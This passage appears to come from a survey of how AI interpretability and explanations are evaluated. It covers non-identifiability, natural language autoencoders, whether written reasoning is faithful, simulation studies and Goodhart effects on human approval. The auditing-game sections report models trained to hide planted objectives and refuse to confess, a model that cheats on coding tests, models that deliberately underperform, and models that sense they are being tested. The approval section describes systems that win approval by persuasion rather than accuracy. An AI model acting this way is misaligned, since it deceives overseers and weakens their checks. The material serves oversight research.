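- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. An explanation with one weight per input can't describe a loan model in which debt counts only against the self-employed.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as income and postcode did in the example above.
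- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** An analyst finds that a probe can read applicants' ages from a network's activity, and announces that the network uses age in its decisions.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch, which better statistics and baselines can address. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deeper problem because it remains even when the analyst has unlimited data and makes no mistakes.

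### Why incompatible explanations can fit equally well

The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a toy system that fits the loan case. Suppose two internal units in a network, A and B, each turn on when an applicant's postcode is on the penalised list, and the network refuses the applicant if either unit is on. One analyst switches B off, sees that every decision stays the same, and reports that the postcode acts through A. Another switches A off and reports that it acts through B. Both explanations fit every decision, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. An engineer who believed the first report and removed A would find that the model still refused the same people.

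Researchers have disabled seemingly essential components of real networks and found that other components compensated, which is called the hydra effect. In exhaustive studies of small networks, researchers have also found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in networks with random weights.

In the toy system, the analysts can tell the explanations apart by forcing one unit on at a time. If they force A on for an applicant from an ordinary postcode, the network refuses the applicant, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts an approval. Forcing B on rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way. The remaining explanation is that either unit is enough for a refusal.

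The paper generalises this by treating an explanation as a device for answering questions about a model. The error of an explanation *e* is

*L*(*e*) = the average, over the chosen questions *q*, of *D*(the model's true answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate reaches the lowest possible error. If some candidate answers everything correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect candidates, and removing questions can only increase it. "What does the model decide about past applicants?" leaves three perfect explanations of the toy system, and adding "What would it decide if we forced A or B on?" leaves one. The hard part in a large network is knowing which components to force.

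The proposed remedy is mostly better reporting. Researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how much error the best one leaves. They should give a range of uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives, such as shuffled labels, a network with random weights or a half-trained version of the same model. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. They could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but readers would be able to see that they had done so.

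Many researchers would reply that an explanation only has to be useful for a stated purpose, which is close to the view of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In the bail study, the explanation based on jail time and missed court dates was right 98% of the time, so it would serve someone who only wanted to predict the model's output for defendants like those on record. But it was useless for deciding whether the model should be deployed, which is what the students used it for.

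*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts the reply, but adds that usefulness also needs a baseline. If doctors seem to benefit from a heat map, researchers should check that they wouldn't benefit as much from a heat map of a random network. The two positions are closer than they look, because stating a purpose is another way of choosing the questions. An explanation becomes risky when people reuse it for a purpose that nobody tested. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm face the same difficulty, since they need evidence that rules out other algorithms.

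### From internal numbers to English and back

Labels and heat maps at least look like technical output that an expert should interpret. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026 produce ordinary English sentences about a model's internal state. This is the method, mentioned earlier, that trains explanations without using readers' judgments. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

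1. The original model reads some text. Researchers record its activation, the list of numbers inside it at one layer and one position in the text.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives those numbers in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original numbers.
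4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original numbers and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with closeness as its reward.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. So the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations, but people can't necessarily take them at face value.

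Gibberish would earn just as high a reward if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting far from its initial style. To produce the summaries, they prompted Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbaliser therefore learned to write about a model's thoughts from another model's guesses, and its descriptions are readable because of this preparation, not the reconstruction test.

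Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test can't show that a description is true. They separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If the second part said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers, so a false claim could score as well as a true one. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

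To test a claim about what an activation does, researchers need to change the activation. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had not played the role they thought, the replacement would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

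Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone either, and checked each of their case studies by other means:

- **Planning a rhyme.** Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time the change produced the rhyme they wanted.
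- **Answering in Russian.** An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker well before there was any plausible cue. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.
- **Ignoring a tool.** The model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that. A separate method for tracing which features influence an output agreed.
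- **Following a reward.** A prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the model's activity, produced more odd numbers. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, however, and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

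The Russian case is the most persuasive of these because the description led researchers to a fact about the world that they could check without the autoencoder. The editing experiments show that the descriptions connect to something that affects the model's output. Šekrst and Geld point out that this something could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers, since the same edit would change any of them.

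The descriptions also contain plain errors. One for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, so they advise reading the descriptions for themes. Claims that recurred at several positions were also more likely to be true. When they removed claims one at a time, losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the trend was too noisy to identify individual errors, and false claims related to the topic mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

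If training rewarded accuracy, errors should become rarer as training continues. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the quality of the writing declined. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that errors increased in three families of open models, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Training with the standard method made the descriptions more useful for predicting what a model would do, but also added more unsupported details. A modified method, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept these gains and slowed the growth of errors.

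A verbaliser might also earn its reward by repeating the text the model is reading, without revealing anything about how the model processes it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such methods. It tested twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it, and the verbaliser's descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. Copying can't explain that, although the verbaliser might have guessed the word from the hints.

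All the error rates concern claims that people can check against the text. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what a model believes or intends, which matter most for safety. For example, Anthropic's general-audience announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such readings by comparing tests with real use, making test prompts more realistic, and pushing the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of being tested. The readings generally changed as expected, even where the model wrote nothing about a test.

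Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. This is a good objection to the first two comparisons but a weaker one to the third, because the researchers derived the push from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt that didn't. But the third comparison mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when researchers have put it there. The readings can also be too low. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, they showed less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing.

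People disagree about whether the descriptions are "faithful" partly because they use the word in two ways. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, and explicitly leaves aside whether it describes what the model goes on to compute. A description could pass that test and still give the wrong reason for the model's answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the two kinds of claim in separate fields, and marking any claim about purpose as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. They also propose an easy first check, which is to edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for that claim. If it does, researchers can apply the difference to the model and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

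These qualifications are easy to overlook. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and says it looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them. But its announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld cite news reports that the method revealed AI models' actual thoughts. They worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

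### Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text is the explanation that people see most often. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that changed the outcome. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023, and experiments published in 2025 found them again, as Šekrst and Geld recount. In a related test, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same, so it can't have depended on every written step.

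These experiments work because the researchers know what they changed. They don't show how often a model's stated reasoning omits an influence that nobody planted. An incomplete account may still be partly right, and even unfaithful reasoning can be useful, because a reader can check a proof without knowing whether the model used it to reach its answer.

People misreport their own reasons too. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. These reasons were worded much like genuine ones. The experimenters could tell the difference only because they had a record of the original choice.

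The reports from Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 and from OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra suggest that written reasoning may now be getting less informative. A model that needs fewer written steps can leave out more of what determined its answer without writing anything false. If a monitor finds no mention of a forbidden plan in such a model's reasoning, that is weaker evidence that there was no plan than it would be for a model that had to work everything out in writing.

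## How can understanding be tested without asking people how they feel?

Researchers can test whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do and then checking their predictions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict how the output would change if the input were different, such as if an applicant's income were $5,000 higher. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs correctly. A more demanding test is to hide a flaw in a system and ask people to find it.

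### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students did the following:

1. They studied 16 examples of the model's decisions.
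2. They predicted its decisions on new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted how the model would treat an edited version of each case, before and after seeing an explanation of its decision on the original.

Some earlier experiments asked people to predict the model's output on the same cases that the explanations covered. That can make the test trivial, because some explanations, such as LIME's, include an estimate of that output. Hase and Bansal tested students on different cases from the ones explained. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that students couldn't succeed by simply giving the right answer.

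Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 71% of the income model's decisions, and LIME raised this by 11 points. "Prototype" explanations, which point to a similar case from the training data, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from 63%. None of the other 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. With 20 comparisons, even the two significant gains are uncertain. But the margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so some of the other explanations may have helped too.

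The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

The same students took the test first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used separate groups instead. The study recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed data from about 240 for each of three image models. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images with no explanations in view, and repeated this twice with other images. Six groups each studied with heat maps from a different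 explanation method. Another group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the image, which had nothing to do with the model.

| Correct predictions in the last round | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM map | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
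| SmoothGrad map | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which is easy to see on a heat map. Some of the maps also helped people predict a model's answers on leaves, which most people can't classify themselves. None of the six methods reliably helped people predict the model's answers on the foxes, which it often confused.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show people which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. A map might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model is using their size, shape or colour. As evidence, they found that maps helped people less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. But they used only three tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could explain this result. A standard automatic score for faithfulness, based on how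 much the model's output changes when researchers delete the highlighted pixels, did not predict which maps would help.

### When language models explain themselves

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and use its explanation to guess how it will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. Its explanation was a reasonable statement about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader trying to predict GPT-4's other answers.

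The researchers generated related questions for each explanation and had people work out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes-or-no questions that required some factual reasoning, GPT-3.5's actual answers matched the implied ones about 77% of the time, and GPT-4's matched 81 to 84% of the time. When the researchers made a model defend answers it had not chosen, the match rate fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can expose bad explanations.

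People's plausibility ratings for explanations had almost no correlation with how well those explanations predicted the model's other answers (at most about 0.02). Noise in the ratings doesn't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4.

Chen and colleagues had no group that made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from their figures how much the explanations helped. The models got about 76% of the original questions right, so someone who ignored the explanations and just gave true answers might have predicted the models' answers nearly as well as someone who used them.

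Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first from the original question and answer alone, then with GPT-4's explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

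Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people anticipate the model. But a gain of 14 answers could easily be due to chance, and the volunteers were seeing the questions for the second time, which may also have made them more confident. How the researchers altered the questions affected the volunteers' predictions far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, volunteers predicted 82% of answers when the change was from "all" to "some" or similar, but only 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the question. A researcher could make the same model look easy or hard to understand by choosing different questions.

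Language models are cheaper test subjects than people, but their results can be very different. When models acted as the predictors, explanations raised a strong model's average score by about 15 points and a weaker model's by about 31. Some of that gain may have come from guessing more often, since the models could apparently decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. A team that tested its explanations only on language models could therefore badly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

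### Comparison groups and placebos

A prediction score means little without a comparison. Suppose a bank asks loan officers to predict a model's decisions on past applications, 70% of which the model refused. An officer who always predicts a refusal will score 70%. Officers who have seen only the model's decisions score 74%, and those who have also seen explanations score 76%. But when the officers rate how well they understand the model, the first group averages 3 out of 7 and the second averages 6.

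Accuracy was 76% with the explanations, only 2 points higher than without them, and always predicting the most common outcome would have scored 70%. A bank that reported only the 76% and the rating of 6 would make its explanation method look excellent. Even if each group had made 2,000 independent predictions, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 2.7 points either way, so the explanations might have added nothing. The difference in ratings is much larger, but it shows only that the officers felt they understood more.

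The bank could improve the test by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that always guessing the same outcome would score only 50%. It could also give a third group placebic explanations, such as reasons drawn at random. If those officers also scored 76%, the gain would have come from something other than the content of the real explanations, such as paying closer attention.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 online workers that used such a placebo. Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in New York. The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature mattered, and the placebo group saw random bars.

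People shown random charts, which served as a placebo, chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people shown charts from SHAP, a widely used explanation method. SHAP added 6.8 points over the placebo, though the gain would seem to be 11.6 points if measured against a coin flip. The two simpler methods in the experiment did no better than the placebo.

Participants shown random charts did best on the version of the data with more features, where 60.2% of their choices were correct. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants without useful information chose whichever model had the smaller error on the example shown, despite instructions not to. That rule would have been right on 6 of the 10 examples. Without a placebo group, the researchers might have attributed this success to the explanations. However, participants only had to choose the better of two models, which someone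 could do without being able to predict what either would do.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed two tasks for comparing very different visual explanations and ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The models identified bird species, which most people can't do, and the researchers hid the species names so participants had to use the explanations.

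| Explanation | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet (matching parts of other photos) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree (matching parts, in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct. Grad-CAM, which had done poorly on the agreement task, did best here, with people choosing correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. In those same cases, they could identify the model's own choice 53.6% of the time, so they could predict the model to some extent, but this didn't help them find the right bird.

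Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing how they had done. Although the explanations had often failed to help them, on average they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses.

*HIVE* has no group without explanations because, with the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for its answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on fine scales. It also objects that *HIVE* sorts the matching parts by class and hides their scores, which is not how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people found the originals overwhelming, but this made the study a less fair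 test of the methods.

### Predicting without understanding, and understanding without using it

People can predict a model's output in familiar cases out of habit, without knowing how the model works. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations of language models, makes this harder by using test inputs that differ systematically from the ones used for learning. For the loan model, officers could be asked to predict decisions on high earners from the penalised postcodes.

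This helps, but somebody has to think of the right cases. If nobody at the bank suspects that postcode matters, nobody will put those applicants in the test. A stronger test would be to ask people what change to the model would alter its behaviour, and then make that change, because a habit formed from watching the model would help them less.

Another objection is that people may do well on a prediction test but behave differently at work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a certain percentage of fat. Some explanations listed ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four photographs of similar meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, and in the other, 102 people judged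 the fat content themselves, most with the AI's recommendations.

People who had to predict the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but most preferred the photographs. Most people making their own decisions preferred the ingredients, even though, when the AI was wrong, this group was right only 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with photographs. The prediction test did not show this difference.

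Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study explanations that they would skim at work. They saw a hint of this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction test did, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

Their experiment is a stronger reason to avoid relying on one test than to reject simulation in general. Participants could see the explanation of the very decision they were predicting, which Hase and Bansal had specifically avoided. A test on new or altered meals might have shown a difference. But even a perfect simulation test would measure only whether people understand a system when they try to. A bank that wants its officers to catch errors also needs to find out whether they use that understanding when they are busy, which requires an experiment that measures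 their decisions on right and wrong recommendations separately.

### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, organisers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. This is harder than prediction because nobody tells the auditors which cases to look at. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can check whether the auditors found it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences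 and to hide this. To succeed, auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting supposed errors in the scoring. Noticing that it kept suggesting chocolate was not enough.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access to the training data seems to have been important, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on it. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, querying models without seeing inside them was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

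Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, using different training methods. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

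The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many text openings for the target model to continue outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than this, though some did better than conversation on the easier models. A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

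The agent also often failed to understand evidence it had already found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, conversation summaries plainly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". This gap is a good reason to judge an interpretability tool by what investigators conclude with it, not by whether its output contains the answer.

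Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents audit the model from the 2025 game using natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words. With this tool, agents could find the root cause even without the training data, typically by getting the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then reading a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The technology site Noqta reports success rates of 12 to 15% with natural language autoencoders and under 3% for the baselines.

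The tool's advantage depended on what else the agents had. When they could search only the early training data, which contained the fake Oxford study, they did well without the tool. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. The tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd preferences they found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but favors the kind of tool they were testing.

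Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later made the tests more specific in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They tested whether these descriptions can reveal knowledge a model has not expressed, show that a hint misled it, or show that it silently made something up. Scores on every test improved early in training, but some could fall again as training continued. Developers who keep training until the descriptions reconstruct the model's activity as well as possible may end up with a worse tool for audits.

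### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model for one specific behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of its internal activity, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. In their experiments, the type of training made a large difference to how often agents succeeded. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

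Nobody can calculate a success rate for natural flaws, because nobody knows how many an audit missed. Researchers have used natural language autoencoders to find a flaw that nobody had planted, the faulty training examples that made Claude reply in Russian, but a list of such discoveries contains only the successes. When researchers plant the flaws themselves, they can count how many an audit misses. Finding obvious planted flaws is only a minimum standard, but a tool that fails it is unlikely to be reliable on subtle natural ones.

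Auditing games should also include models with nothing planted in them, to check whether auditors report problems that aren't there. Researchers run their analyses on random networks for the same reason. An auditor who reports a sinister motive in every model will catch every model that has one, but will also be wrong about the rest. *AuditBench* doesn't penalise this, since an agent can guess wrong nine times and still get full credit if the tenth guess is right. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know which of the ten guesses to believe.

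When an AI agent does the auditing, it is also unclear which human understands the model. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment, the target, the auditor and the grader were all versions of Claude. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader, but after that a run could succeed without any person learning anything. This matters little for comparing tools, the main purpose of these experiments. People could also have good reason to trust an agent's reports if its record is good enough.

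But people who read an agent's report may feel that they understand the model when they don't. Researchers could test this by giving some people the correct report on the chocolate-loving model and others an equally fluent report that attributes its behavior to a different flaw. Both groups would then predict how the model would respond to new requests, including ones that neither report mentions. If readers of the correct report predicted no better than the others, they would not have understood the model, even if the agent had.

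## When does human approval carry information about an AI system?

Human approval is evidence that an AI system's answer is good only if people approve of good answers more often than bad ones. A high approval rate doesn't show that they do. A system can even raise its approval rate by getting people to approve of bad answers as often as good ones.

### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of an approval exactly. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that an answer is right with the chance that it is wrong:

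odds that an approved answer is right = odds before anyone looked × (acceptance when right ÷ acceptance when wrong)

Suppose 70% of a system's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. People approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3. An approval therefore triples the odds to 7 to 1, and an approved answer is right 87.5% of the time. Now suppose a more persuasive system is right just as often, but people approve 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio is now 1, so an approval leaves the odds at 7 to 3.

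| | First system | More persuasive system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 70% |
| Acceptance when right | 90% | 95% |
| Acceptance when wrong | 30% | 95% |
| Total approval | 72% | 95% |
| Approved answers that are right | 87.5% | 70% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 25% | 70% |

An approved answer from the second system is exactly as likely to be right as one that nobody has looked at. But a company that tracked only total approval would see a 23-point gain and conclude that the second system was much better.

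The ratio in the formula is 1 exactly when discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is zero, but the two measures can rank reviewers differently. A strict reviewer who approves 30% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has a gap of only 27 points, compared with 60 for the first system's users. But the strict reviewer's ratio is 10, so the answers they approve are right about 96% of the time. They also reject most of the right answers.

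In real tasks, a person's acceptance of an AI's answer can be weak evidence that the answer is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews with an AI adviser. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements. By Bayes' rule, knowing that the person switched raises the probability that the AI was right only to about 73%.

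As with explanations, a system that only makes people more willing to agree can still improve their decisions. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done better by agreeing with it more often. But their agreement would have been no better as evidence about any particular review.

More approvals help only if they are independent. Independent approvals from two of the first system's users would multiply the odds by 9, so an answer they both approved would be right 95% of the time. If the same wrong answers fool everyone, further approvals add nothing to the first.

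Developers also use total approval to estimate how accurate a whole system is. With the first system's acceptance rates, approval is 30% plus 0.6 times the percentage of right answers, so 72% approval implies 70% accuracy. This works only while the acceptance rates stay fixed. The same calculation applied to the persuasive system's 95% approval gives an accuracy of 108%, which is impossible and should make developers suspicious. A slightly less persuasive system with 85% approval would seem to be 92% accurate, a plausible figure that would not reveal the error.

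### Choosing systems by approval

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). The law predicts that approval will stop being a good measure whenever developers make it a target, either by keeping the version of a system that people like best or by training a system to win approval.

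A simple model shows why it matters how easily people can check quality. Suppose a developer compares many versions of a system, and a version's approval score is *k* × quality + ability to convince. Here *k* measures how visible quality is to the people who approve. If quality and the ability to convince are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, the share of a high scorer's lead that comes from quality is on average

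*k*² / (*k*² + 1)

Quality accounts for half of the lead when *k* is 1, 20% when *k* is 0.5, and 1% when *k* is 0.1. So approval might be a decent way to choose between programs that people can run but a poor way to choose between sources of legal advice. When *k* is 0.1, choosing by approval is nearly useless, but the winner is still slightly better than average.

Approval can do worse than this. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to approval, they are:

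- **Regressional.** Approval is an imperfect measure of quality, so the top scorers owe part of their score to something else, as in the model above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and considers it the easiest kind to correct, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its high scores.
- **Extremal.** Approval tracks quality for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. Strong selection finds answers unlike any that people have learned to judge.
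- **Causal.** Something that goes along with quality doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but choosing the longest answers doesn't then make them more informative.
- **Adversarial.** The system itself manipulates the measure. The same paper judged the models it studied too weak to do this, but expected that later ones might, and warned against extrapolating its results to them.

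How badly selection fails also depends on how often there are extreme gaps between the measure and the goal. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the gaps follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law, in which a few gaps are enormous, the correlation can turn negative, and pushing the measure higher makes things worse. The paper suggests that keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates could then be counterproductive, even when the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal, and also find an example with extreme gaps in which optimising too far is counterproductive.

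Whether human approval fits the mild case or the severe one is an empirical question. It would be the mild case if a confident tone raised every answer's score by a few points, and closer to the severe case if a trick made almost any answer look right.

When people can game a signal, raising the stakes makes it less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a signal. As the rewards grow or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn more about who is good at gaming and less about how people would naturally act. Letting more observers see the signal can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. A company's internal ratings might lose value this way once customers start choosing products by them.

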